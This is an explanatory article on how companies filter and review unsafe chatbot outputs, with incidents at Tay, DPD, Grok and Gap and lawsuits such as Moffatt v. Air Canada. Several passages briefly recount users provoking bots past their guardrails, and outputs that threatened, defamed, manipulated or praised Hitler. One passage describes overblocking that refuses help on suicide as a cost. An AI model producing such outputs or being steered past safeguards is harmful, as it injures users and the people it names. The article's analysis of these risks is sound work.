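# Content filtering and human review of unsafe AI outputs: reputational and legal risk

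## What an unsafe completion is and what happens to it

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to a message. Banks, retailers, airlines and software firms now offer these models to the public as chatbots and assistants. Most replies are harmless, but a few contain threats, slurs, sexual material about children or encouragement to self-harm, which can bring the company bad press, a lawsuit or an investigation. To keep harmful replies from users, companies usually combine automatic filters, stock messages that replace blocked replies, and people who judge the doubtful cases.

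A completion, or output, is a model's reply to a prompt, the message it receives. A completion is unsafe if it falls in a category that the company's policy or the law forbids. Because policies differ, the same text can be unsafe in one product and acceptable in another. Some material, such as sexual content involving minors, is forbidden practically everywhere, but the rules for most other material depend on who runs the product and whom it is for.

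The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer offers a product built on the model under its own name. A filter vendor supplies the content filter, a system separate from the main model that labels prompts or outputs and can trigger a block, a replacement or a review. In human review, a trained reviewer judges a flagged output, conversation or account. The user writes the prompt, reads what comes back and sometimes reports it. One firm can fill several roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models, runs ChatGPT on them and offers a filter to other companies. A bank that buys its model and filter from outside is only a deployer, but it still has to choose what to forbid, how strictly to filter, and what the customer sees in place of a blocked output.

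### The usual categories

General-purpose filters screen for much the same content. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the company's free filter, describes 13 labels that fall into six groups.

| Category | What falls in it | Narrower labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | Hatred based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability or caste | With violence or serious harm |
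| Harassment | Harassing language towards any target | With violence or serious harm |
| Sexual content | Content meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services; sex education is exempt | Anyone under 18 |
| Self-harm | Content that promotes, encourages or depicts suicide, cutting or eating disorders | Stated intent; instructions |
| Violence | Depictions of death, violence or injury | Graphic detail |
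| Dangerous instructions ("illicit") | Advice on how to commit illicit acts | With violence or getting a weapon |

In OpenAI's own example, hatred of chess players counts as harassment rather than hate, because chess players are not a protected group. OpenAI's filter returns a score between 0 and 1 for each label. A still from a war film, for example, scored about 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. Microsoft uses four categories (hate, sexual, violence and self-harm) and grades each as safe, low, medium or high.

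Most factual errors are quality problems rather than safety problems. A chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours for a branch has failed its user but has not broken a safety policy. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the financial data company Bloomberg, notes that practitioners separate quality hazards such as unreliability from safety hazards such as weapons or adult content. Improving answers is therefore a separate task from moderating sensitive topics. Some errors are still unsafe completions, because a false statement that damages someone's reputation may be defamation and a misleading statement about an investment may break financial rules.

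A refusal is a completion in which the model declines a request, which training can lead it to do. A fallback response is what the user receives in place of a blocked output, and it normally comes from the deployer's software. The two may look identical to the user. OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject, so a flag alone does not show that the output was unsafe.

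An unsafe completion differs from an offensive social network post in its authorship, which also matters in court, and in how it reaches people. A post is written by a person, and other users can see and report it. A chatbot's reply comes from the company's own product and usually reaches one person within seconds, so the company can stop it only before delivery. The detection technology overlaps. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety*, for example, covers content from both models and people.

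### One sentence in two settings

A history lesson might include the sentence "Nazi propaganda blamed Jewish bankers for Germany's troubles, and the regime went on to murder six million Jews," which is accurate and unremarkable there. If a bank's chatbot gave the same sentence to a customer who asked why her mortgage rate had gone up, it would be a disaster for the bank, even though the sentence endorses nothing.

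A general filter handles this badly. Microsoft's definitions treat history as a safe context for terms related to hate, but they rate historical references to genocide as medium for violence, even without endorsement. Microsoft sets the default threshold, the level at which the filter starts to block, at medium for both prompts and completions, so the filter may well remove the sentence from a history tutor, where it belongs. It may also correctly remove the sentence from the bank's chatbot, though for a reason unrelated to banking. The tutor's deployer could raise the threshold to high, but that would also let through instructions for violent acts against a person, which Microsoft rates as medium too.

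For a bank, the more worrying sentences would look innocent almost anywhere else, such as "Move your savings into this fund now, it will double by spring." Amazon's cloud documentation, *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, lists a banking application that blocks illegal investment advice as an example use, but someone has to set up that block. Under one general-purpose safety benchmark, financial advice is acceptable if it comes with a disclaimer. Gehrmann and colleagues point out that this may not satisfy the rules that bind financial firms.

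They also measured how much a general filter misses. Their list of forbidden content for finance includes trading advice, leaks of non-public information and anything off topic. In four exercises, testers tried to provoke bad answers from financial question-answering systems, and trained annotators judged 772 of the 7,340 outputs unsafe. The team then ran four guard models, which are language models adapted to work as content filters, over the same outputs. With their standard instructions, the guard models caught between 1% and 12% of the unsafe outputs. When the researchers added the financial categories to the instructions, the best of the four caught 25%, but it also flagged about a third of a separate set of 649 ordinary business questions. These guard models are now old and the exact figures have surely changed, but the cause has probably changed less. The team suspects that the filters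 had learned their own developers' categories too well to adapt to new ones.

The same study separates outputs that break rules from outputs that merely look terrible, which it calls "social media headline risk". These categories correspond to legal and reputational exposure. Reputational exposure is the risk that an output makes customers, investors or others think badly enough of a company to stop dealing with it. This is close to the definition of reputational risk used by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (2019), which sets international standards for banks. Legal exposure is the risk that an output leads to fines, penalties, damages or settlements, which the committee lists in *OPE10 Definitions and application*.

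An output can create reputational risk or legal risk alone, because the public reacts to how it looks, while liability depends on whether someone broke a rule. A chatbot that swears at a customer may attract wide attention online the same day without breaking any law. If a bank's chatbot gives one customer a misleading account of a fund, the bank may have breached the rules on client communications even if nobody ever posts about it.

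### The path of a message

A hypothetical bank's chatbot sends 1,000,000 responses a month, of which 1 in 2,000, or 500 a month, is unsafe when it leaves the model. This invented rate is much lower than the roughly one in ten in Bloomberg's exercises, because those testers were trying to provoke unsafe outputs, while a bank's customers mostly ask about cards and overdrafts. The bank licenses its model from a developer and its filter from a vendor. It wrote the policy itself and employs a few reviewers.

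A customer asks the chatbot to help him word a message to a friend who has not repaid a loan.

**Prompt check.** The filter labels the customer's message first. If it finds a violation, processing can stop there. In Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, the user then gets a preset message, and the deployer pays for the check but not for the model's work (AWS, *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*). Checking early can also save time. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) built a filtering system around a small language model and sent it 400 harmful prompts. Without the prompt check, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.25% to 6.75%, and the average request took about 4 seconds instead of 0.3. Removing only the output check did not change the share that succeeded, presumably because the prompts were obviously harmful. The bank customer's message is harmless and passes the check.

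**Generation.** The model drafts a reply. Some systems take other steps first. Zhou and colleagues' system classifies what the user wants, so that a message suggesting a risk of self-harm can trigger special instructions, and looks for documents that could support the answer. In the bank's case, the model writes a letter mentioning that the sender knows where the friend's children go to school.

**Output check.** The filter, either a small classifier or a guard model, now scores the draft. The score for threatening harassment is above the bank's threshold, so the filter flags the letter.

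**Release or fallback.** What happens next depends on how the bank has connected the filter to its own software. AWS's filter replaces a failed response with a preset message, or masks sensitive information in it, and passes everything else on unchanged. OpenAI can return scores with the completion, but the deployer's software has to read them and decide what to show the user. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring a check's results. They let the prompt check run and record its verdicts as usual but stopped enforcing them, and the share of harmful requests that the system stopped fell from 81.5% to 54.0%.

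Even a correctly connected filter can let harmful text reach the customer. Many chatbots stream their replies, displaying the text as the model generates it. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, its service cuts a stream off when the filter detects harmful content, by which time the customer may have read part of the reply. OpenAI's scores arrive only after the whole output has been generated. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the reply goes out unfiltered, with an error notice in the accompanying data that the bank's software must check for.

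Here everything works. The customer sees a fallback response, perhaps a sentence saying that the chatbot cannot help with that message.

**Logging.** The bank needs a record of each filtering decision. Zhou and colleagues store the check that made the decision, the rule or threshold behind it, the evidence, the outcome and the time. In their sample records, a simple pattern rule stopped a request for bomb-making instructions in under a millisecond, and a question about the capital of France passed in 917 milliseconds. Records of passes are worth keeping because they include every unsafe output the filter missed, and because the bank will want to know which checks a conversation went through if the customer complains weeks later. The blocked text can be harder to keep. When Microsoft's filter blocks a reply that is not streaming, the service normally returns no text, so the bank may have the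 customer's message but not the sentence that caused the block.

**Review queue.** The bank's rules send some flags to a human reviewer, and user reports can join the same queue. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes a combination of automated systems and trained experts who review reports about ChatGPT. The bank's supplier may also run a separate review. Microsoft lets authorised employees look at flagged content and confirm or correct the filter's label. Customers can apply to modify this monitoring, and Microsoft does not carry out the human review for those it approves. Microsoft is looking for misuse of its service, so a bank that is worried about bad investment advice needs its own reviewers.

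**Decision.** The reviewer reads the exchange and decides whether the output was actually unsafe. She can also escalate it to someone with more expertise or authority, or act against an account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, limits on sharing and loss of access as possible actions. It says that the company considers legal requirements, severity and repeat violations, and that users can appeal. The bank's reviewer confirms that the output was a threat but takes no action against the customer's account, because he asked for a polite reminder and the model added the threat.

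**Feedback.** The reviewer's verdict can lead the bank to change its policy, its filter or both. Gehrmann and colleagues recommend using reviewed cases as labelled examples to improve the filter. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 conversations paired with 3,000 written policies, tests filters that take the deployer's policy as part of their input. With such a filter, the bank could in principle edit the policy instead of retraining the model, which may be faster. The bank would have reason to check that an edit had worked, since adding categories to the instructions did little for three of the four filters in the Bloomberg study. Vendors also change their filters on their own. AWS applies updates automatically and advises customers to keep testing, and OpenAI warns that thresholds tied to its scores may need recalibration after an upgrade. After each such change, the bank can use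 the threatening letter and the reviewer's label as a test case.

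## How unsafe outputs damage a company's reputation

If the filter had missed the threatening letter in the bank example, the customer would have read it under the bank's logo and could have posted a screenshot. Reputational damage often starts this way. People who see the screenshot attribute the words to the company whose name is on the product, even if another company trained the model. Journalists report on posts that spread, and their stories reach people who never saw the original. Some customers, advertisers, employees or governments may then reduce or end their dealings with the company, which costs it money.

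An unsafe output does not always damage a company's reputation. The customer may not take a screenshot, the screenshot may not spread, and people who laugh at the company may still buy from it. An output can also make the news without being toxic. In 2026, customers of Woolworths, an Australian supermarket chain, reported that its shopping assistant, Olive, had claimed to have an "angry mother". Woolworths had to adjust the bot, and the trade publication CX Today covered the story in *Woolworths “Angry Mother” AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses* (2026).

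### Four incidents

Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Within a day Tay had posted that the Holocaust never happened and had used offensive terms for a prominent female game developer, as Ingram (2016) reported. Users produced some of its worst posts simply by telling Tay to repeat them, but others were its own answers to questions.

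Microsoft's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), describes the extensive filtering, user studies and stress tests that the company says it carried out before launching the bot. Microsoft also had experience with a similar bot in China, XiaoIce, which some 40 million people used. But it had not prepared for a coordinated attack on one particular vulnerability, and it called this failure a "critical oversight". Its first statement, the day after the launch, had been more relaxed and treated inappropriate responses as part of how the bot learned, but a day later the company took full responsibility.

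Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and the clearest damage was the loss of the product. Apart from an accidental reappearance during testing a week later, Tay never came back, and Microsoft moved on to another bot, Zo. People also remembered the episode. *Sorry, Siri*, an article about brands and algorithms from the Texas McCombs business school, opens with the example of Tay.

DPD, a parcel delivery firm, had a much milder failure in January 2024. A customer, Ashley Beauchamp, could not get a useful answer from its support chatbot, so he started playing with it, asking it to recommend better delivery firms and to "exaggerate and be over the top in your hatred". According to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*, the bot swore at him, called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world" and criticised it in a haiku. One post about the exchange received 800,000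 views in 24 hours.

DPD said that it had used AI in the chat successfully for years, that an error had followed a system update the day before, and that it had disabled the AI part immediately. Fortune (2024) noted that the chatbot seemed to be back online by the following Monday. The visible harm to DPD was a short outage and a lot of ridicule. A better filter would have stopped the swearing, but it would not have addressed Beauchamp's original complaint that the bot was "utterly useless at answering any queries".

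Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users in public posts on X (formerly Twitter). Its unsafe outputs, like Tay's, can therefore embarrass the company without anyone sharing a screenshot. On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI temporarily took it offline. This was Grok's second scandal in two months. PolitiFact noted that it had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted in May.

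xAI's apology came late that Friday, as reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company blamed an update to code that ran before the language model, not the model itself. For 16 hours, according to the statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), old code had made Grok susceptible to what users were posting on X, extremist views included. xAI said that it had removed the code and restructured the system.

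Governments also reacted. Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdogan, and Grok's remarks about Polish politicians led to a complaint to the European Commission, according to Maginative. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles federal technology contracts, was close to a deal with xAI but backed out after the posts, according to emails obtained by WIRED and summarised in The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk’s xAI a huge contract*. heise's *Grok's anti-Semitic tirades cost xAI government contract* adds that other leading AI companies did get such partnerships. This is the only one of the four incidents with a specific lost deal.

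In December 2025, someone got the clothing retailer Gap's shopping chatbot to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. Gap had bought the bot from Sierra, a startup valued at $10 billion. The Information, which broke the story, reported that Sierra had apologised to Gap and blamed a "bad actor". Sierra said the same person had attacked more than a dozen of its clients' bots. EMARKETER's *Gap’s AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns* recounts Sierra's explanation that its abuse detection had stopped every attempt except the one on Gap, where someone had "inadvertently misconfigured" the guardrails. Sierra corrected the settings, the bot stayed online, and EMARKETER saw relatively little fallout.

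Later retellings made the story worse for Gap. In *The Gap incident*, a marketing post on a vendor's blog, Chai wrote that Gap had apologised publicly, but in the original report Sierra apologised to Gap. She also disputed that the incident was a sophisticated attack, saying users "simply asked off-topic questions". That is plausible, though her employer has an interest in saying so. One of The Information's reporters easily got other companies' bots off topic. A chatbot on the site of Glean, an AI search startup, advised him on how much vodka to buy for a party of 20, and one from the software firm AutoRabit suggested a smaller dose of magic mushrooms for beginners.

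DPD, xAI and Sierra all traced their failures to an update or a setting in the software around the model. This explanation is convenient for them, because a bad update sounds easier to fix than a bad model. But if it is right, a company has to repeat its pre-launch tests whenever anyone changes the prompt, the code or the filter's settings.

### Whom people blame

In a survey about chatbot accuracy, most people held the deployer responsible. YouGov asked 18,000 consumers in 17 markets who should make sure that a chatbot's information is accurate. Research Live's *Brands deemed ‘most to blame’ for chatbot errors, study suggests* reports that 54% chose the company using the chatbot, 26% its developer and only 3% the customer. The survey is only indirect evidence on slurs or threats, but it suggests that blaming Sierra would not have helped Gap much.

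*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) reports eight experiments on how consumers respond when a brand causes harm through an algorithm's error or a human's. Consumers responded less negatively to the brand when an algorithm was at fault. The researchers tested the explanation that people see an algorithm as less able to intend and to act, so they hold it less responsible for the harm, which softens their response to the brand.

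Srinivasan and Abi also found that consumers were less forgiving when the algorithm seemed human, learned from data, did a task that calls for subjective judgement, or interacted with the customer. A modern chatbot usually meets at least three of these four conditions. The Texas McCombs article presents the headline result as encouraging and uses Tay as its example, but Tay arguably met all four. The forgiveness in that result therefore probably applies better to a pricing formula than to a bot with a name and a personality.

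The American Marketing Association (2021) describes a customer service experiment in which 419 angry participants chatted with either a humanlike bot or a plainer one, which either solved their problem or didn't. When the bot failed, participants rated the company lower if the bot was humanlike, but the type of bot made no difference when it succeeded. A follow-up with 192 people indicated that humanlike bots raise expectations, which makes failure more disappointing. Giving a bot a human name and manner may therefore increase the damage each failure does to the company's reputation.

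Blame is more divided when the output is manipulative. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) reports a small study in which participants judged chatbot replies that might mislead or pressure a user. In a scenario about hidden reasoning, 13 participants held the model responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user. Earlier research found that users of ordinary websites overwhelmingly blame the company for such tricks, because somebody had to design them. Some participants in the chatbot study thought manipulation was just how the model worked.

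*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants tended to hold the developer causally responsible even when they thought the AI had played the main role. Adding a developer to the story reduced the responsibility participants assigned to the human user and left their judgement of the AI largely unchanged.

One reason for such mixed results may be that "blame" combines several judgements. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study with mock jurors, separates four of them: whether a party contributed to the harm, whether it meant to, whether it should have prevented it and whether it could have. A reader of the DPD story could easily think that the company should have tested the update and could have done so, even though nobody thinks it meant to swear at a customer.

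Most of this research measures opinions about short scenarios, although Srinivasan and Abi included a donation to charity and two studies of behaviour. A person who rates a company lower after a simulated chat might keep using it for years. Industry surveys need even more care. Srinivasan and Abi cite a 2017 survey in which 78% of chief marketing officers worried that algorithm errors threatened their brands' reputations. According to the Texas McCombs article, apparently about the same survey, the 78% had already been harmed by one kind of error, the placement of their ads next to offensive content.

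### What share prices show

Researchers often estimate the damage from share prices, and the standard method is the event study. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) explains the method. An analyst first uses past data to estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market and with its industry, then uses those relationships to predict the return on the day of the event. The abnormal return is the observed return minus the predicted return, and under certain conditions it measures the effect of the event.

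Suppose a delivery company's shares fall 3% on the day a screenshot spreads. In the past, they have moved by 0.8% for each 1% move in the market, plus 0.5% for each 1% move in the industry. If the market fell 1% that day and the industry 2%, the predicted return is −0.8% − 1.0% = −1.8%, leaving an abnormal return of −1.2%. The market and industry therefore account for more than half of the fall. If the shares often miss the prediction by 1.5% on ordinary days, an analyst cannot tell the −1.2% from noise. If the company also announced poor sales that day, even a large abnormal return would not isolate the effect of the screenshot.

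The most famous figure in this area is the $109 billion, or nearly 8%, that Google lost in market value in one day in February 2023, after a promotional video for its chatbot, Bard, contained an error about the James Webb Space Telescope. Fortune later called it perhaps the costliest AI mishap, but the figure is the whole fall in market value that day, not an estimate of what the error cost. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft's demonstration of its own chatbot at about the same time also contained errors, including some about Gap's financial results, and nobody seems to have noticed for days. Investors may have been reacting less to the error about the telescope than to the impression that Google was falling behind. The error was also a factual mistake rather than toxic content, and it would account for most of any total cost of "AI incidents" that included the $109 billion.

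*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. On average, the failures reduced the value of the firms. Small firms lost proportionally more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Accuracy failures had the largest effect on value, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures. The study is better evidence than any single case, but it covers AI services in general, so offensive replies can account for only some of the failures. The ranking suggests that investors worry more about products that don't work than about products that offend people.

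*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger average abnormal loss of 21.04% after AI incidents. The sample is only five American firms, so a single company with other troubles could account for most of that average. For example, one firm that lost 80% and four that lost about 6% each would produce the same result. This makes the figure too unreliable for a bank to use in a budget.

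The most careful of these studies examines investors' expectations rather than actual incidents. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) treated the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the moment when investors became aware of the technology's promise and risks. They sorted American companies outside the technology sector by their existing environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings. Over roughly two weeks, the worst-rated fifth had abnormal returns of −2.9%, while the best-rated fifth gained about 1%. The gap was wider among firms with more exposure to AI, and it appeared again a year later when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive.

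Options that pay out in a crash became relatively more expensive for firms with poor social ratings, but analysts did not change their earnings forecasts differently for the two groups. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors had begun to demand compensation for the risk of rare, large losses. The effect was strongest for ratings of privacy and data security, and none of these companies' chatbots had insulted anyone. The study supports the idea that markets price in the risk of AI-related scandals before they happen, but it does not show how much a toxic reply would cost a company.

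### What companies tell their investors

Large companies now routinely name AI as a risk. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks in their annual filings by August 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Among financial companies, the number rose from 14 to 63. The group's later release, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, puts the overall share at 83% as of December 2025. In the August count, 38% of companies named a reputational risk from AI, making it the most common type, ahead of cybersecurity at 20% (Carrier Management, 2025).

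*S&P 500 AI-Related Risk Factor Disclosure* (Morrison, 2025) attributes the 38% mostly to risks from implementing and adopting AI and from consumer-facing AI. The figure can therefore include companies that fear a failed internal project rather than toxic outputs. Fortune (2025) lists privacy, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), bias and competition among the specific worries. In the report, "AI" covers robotics and automation as well as language models. Companies also have a legal reason to list many risks, because investors may sue over one that a filing left out. The rise shows that lawyers and boards are now thinking about AI, but it does not measure how often problems occur.

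A few filings are more specific. When SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, filed to go public in May 2026, it warned that Grok's "Spicy" mode carried heightened risks, "including reputational harm", according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). Gizmodo reported that the warning also covered an "Unhinged" voice mode. The company had built both modes on purpose and was still offering them. Grok had already caused a separate scandal over sexualised images before the filing.

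### Whether the damage lasts

Grok's posts were extremely offensive, but xAI recovered quickly. On July 14, 2025, six days after the posts, it announced a contract worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, according to *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received similar awards. Contracts of this kind probably take months to arrange, so the timing does not prove that officials considered the posts and dismissed them. But the posts did not stop the award, and it remained in place after Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned it that September in a letter to the department (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract*, 2025). The GSA also resumed dealings with xAI, later signing an agreement for it to sell Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents, according to Sacra's *xAI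 Gains Pentagon Inclusion Signal*. On this evidence, the posts caused xAI a delay and some scrutiny, plus the loss of any business it would otherwise have won, which nobody can observe.

xAI may be a poor guide for other companies. Its owner is famous and politically connected, and he marketed Grok as "unfiltered", so some customers may have expected trouble. A bank sells trust, and its customers can move their money. Still, the milder cases also faded fast. DPD's chatbot returned within days and Gap's never went offline. Tay was fatal to the product, but it did not keep Microsoft out of the business. In 2023 the company released a Bing chatbot that told a New York Times reporter "I just want to love you", and a Microsoft executive, Yusuf Mehdi, said afterwards that the company did not regret the release (GBH (2023)).

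Most of the event studies cover only days or weeks, so they cannot settle how long the damage lasts. Song and colleagues found that recent failures lowered share prices more than earlier ones did, which is some evidence that investors are not getting used to them. There seems to be no comparable measurement for the public. Judging from the cases, a single offensive output probably does brief damage to a large company. The danger is probably greater for a small firm, for a business that depends on trust, or after repeated failures.

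### Does fear of bad publicity make companies safer?

Companies plainly dislike these episodes, and this suggests an optimistic argument about safety:

1. When a chatbot does harm, the public finds out.
2. Publicity of this kind costs the company money.
3. A company that could lose money this way will prevent the harm.

If all three hold, fear of bad publicity makes chatbots safer, and a company that protects its brand protects its users too.

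**The public finds out.** Many harms happen in private. Someone whom a chatbot encourages to starve herself is unlikely to post the conversation, and a customer who follows bad investment advice may never learn that it was bad. Beauchamp, by contrast, posted his exchange because it was funny. If the hypothetical bank's filter misses 100 of its model's 500 unsafe outputs a month, and one miss in a thousand becomes public, the bank would face one embarrassment about every ten months and hear nothing about the other 999 misses.

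Finance offers some evidence that public records miss harm. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) searched regulators' websites for trading errors that could be attributed to AI and found 20. None appeared in four well-known databases of AI incidents. Trading systems are not chatbots, but the gap shows how much records that depend largely on press coverage can miss.

A defender of the argument can reply that outsiders look for failures. The Information's reporter tested several companies' bots, and lawsuits can make private conversations public years later. Mehdi made a related point about Bing, saying that a company has to test with customers to find problems that do not show up in a lab, though this means customers encounter those problems before the company does. The defender's reply is much weaker for a conversation that goes wrong over several weeks with one vulnerable person than for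 a failure that a stranger can provoke in an afternoon.

**Publicity costs money.** The four incidents are awkward for this premise, since only one of them has a known lost deal, and the customer later came back. The best reply is that companies should worry about the rare disaster and not the typical case. Ceccarelli and Wang build this into a model. They write the probability of a damaging event as

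$$p = p_0 + \eta z(1-s)^2$$

where $p_0$ is the risk that every firm has, $z$ is how much the firm uses AI, $s$ is how well it manages social risks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the other two matter. A badly run firm that improves from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the squared term from 0.64 to 0.36. A well-run firm that improves from 0.8 to 1 reduces it only from 0.04 to 0. For the same use of AI, the first improvement removes seven times as much risk.

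The shape of that curve is an assumption, but the share prices fit it. Shares in the worst-rated fifth of firms did 2.3 percentage points worse than those in the middle fifth, while differences further up the scale were small and statistically insignificant. So investors seem to punish the worst-rated firms, but they give an average company little reason to improve, and an average company can still let many unsafe outputs through.

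A company has cheaper ways to avoid a bad headline than preventing the harm. It can deny the problem, blame the user or say as little as possible. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, examined 9,705 entries in three repositories of AI incidents and needed a separate category, "Avoidance & Denial", for some of the organisations' responses. A company can also block too much. If its chatbot refuses every message that mentions suicide, no reporter will catch it giving dangerous advice on the subject, but a teenager who asks how to help a suicidal friend will get no help.

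Concealing a small scandal can turn it into a large one if a journalist or a court uncovers the concealment, and a bot that refuses too many requests drives customers to a competitor. An honest fix is often also the cheaper one. Sierra, for example, only had to correct its settings. But Grok's record suggests that public embarrassment alone isn't enough to prevent further failures, because xAI had a public scandal in May 2025 and a worse one in July.

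How far the argument holds depends on the type of output. Threats, slurs and sexual material about children hurt users and damage the company's reputation, so a company that wants to protect its name has a strong reason to stop them. DPD's haiku embarrassed the company but hurt nobody. If a bank's chatbot told a pensioner to move her savings into a fund that "will double by spring", it could ruin her financially without attracting any publicity. Bloomberg's tests showed that general-purpose filters are weak at catching this kind of advice, and a bank that set its priorities by press coverage would fix embarrassing outputs like the haiku before it fixed harmful financial advice.

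## When a company is liable in court for what its model says

If the pensioner lost her savings because the bank's chatbot persuaded her to move them, she could sue even if no newspaper reported it. She would have to sue under law that mostly predates chatbots. People who lose money by relying on a false answer usually allege negligent misrepresentation, and people who are falsely accused in a model's output allege defamation. Families of users who were physically harmed allege negligence or a defective product.

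Few of these suits have reached a final judgment, so the stage each has reached matters. On a motion to dismiss, the court assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. Summary judgment comes later, after both sides have exchanged evidence, and ends the case without a trial if no important fact is in dispute. Most American rulings against AI companies so far are refusals to dismiss, which let a case continue without deciding who is right.

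### Negligent misrepresentation

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. The chatbot suggested that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards (Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*). Another page on the website contradicted this. The airline refused a refund, and Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

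The law firm Lerners sets out what the tribunal required:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. The customer relied on the statement.
5. That reliance caused a loss.

In February 2024 the tribunal found that Moffatt had proved all five and awarded $650.88 in damages. On the third, it found that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

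Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He answered that a chatbot is "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline is responsible for all the information there (Low, 2024). Nobody can sue a chatbot, so Moffatt would have had no one to claim from if the tribunal had accepted the airline's argument.

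The decision is famous, but it binds no other court. Hedley (2024) called it low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Air Canada said it would comply, so no higher court examined the reasoning. The chatbot probably wasn't a large language model, since ChatGPT only came out that month. This hardly weakens the case as a guide, because Rivers's answer depended on whose website it was, not on how the software worked.

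The pensioner could use the same five points. The bank would reply that "it will double by spring" is a forecast rather than a statement of fact, and that no sensible person relies on a promise like that. She would answer that banks have knowledge of investments that customers lack. Her case would be worth far more than $650.88, so the bank would defend it much harder.

### Defamation

A defamatory statement is a false one that damages someone's reputation and reaches at least one other person. In the United States, the claimant must also prove fault. A private person generally has to show at least negligence, while a public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The public figure must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require.

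This test is awkward to apply to a model's output because nobody at the company wrote the sentence or read it before the user did, so courts look for a responsible person. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware judge, Adams, wrote that a claimant who sues an institution must eventually show that whoever was responsible for the publication there had the required state of mind.

OpenAI won the first prominent case, a defamation suit by the radio host Mark Walters, when a Georgia court granted it summary judgment in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in another lawsuit, and it falsely replied that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement. That lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters (Covington, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025). *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI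 hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) identifies three independent reasons for the ruling: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, Walters could not prove negligence or actual malice, and he could not show any damage that the law would compensate.

These facts strongly favored OpenAI. The only reader was a journalist who admitted that he had not believed the output, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). Walters was also well known, and OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) argues that he was a national public figure, which raised the standard he had to meet. Any one of the three reasons would have ended the case, so the case is weak support for the general claim that a model's errors can't be defamatory.

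Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has a stronger claim in one respect, because he complained before the outputs he sued over appeared. In October 2025 he sued Google for $15 million over 22 outputs that, among other things, falsely described him as a convicted criminal and said that several women had accused him of sexual assault. He had complained publicly about earlier outputs in December 2023 and February 2024, and he sent Google's legal department two further notices shortly before the first of the 22. He had already sued Meta, which settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser on political bias, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*, an article from The Verge.

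Google argued that Starbuck had not shown who received the outputs, alleged facts amounting to actual malice, or properly alleged damage. Adams rejected all three arguments on July 24, 2026. In Delaware, a claim survives at this stage if success is possible, even if improbable. She considered it possible that the people responsible for Google's AI learned of the falsehoods from the notices and did nothing.

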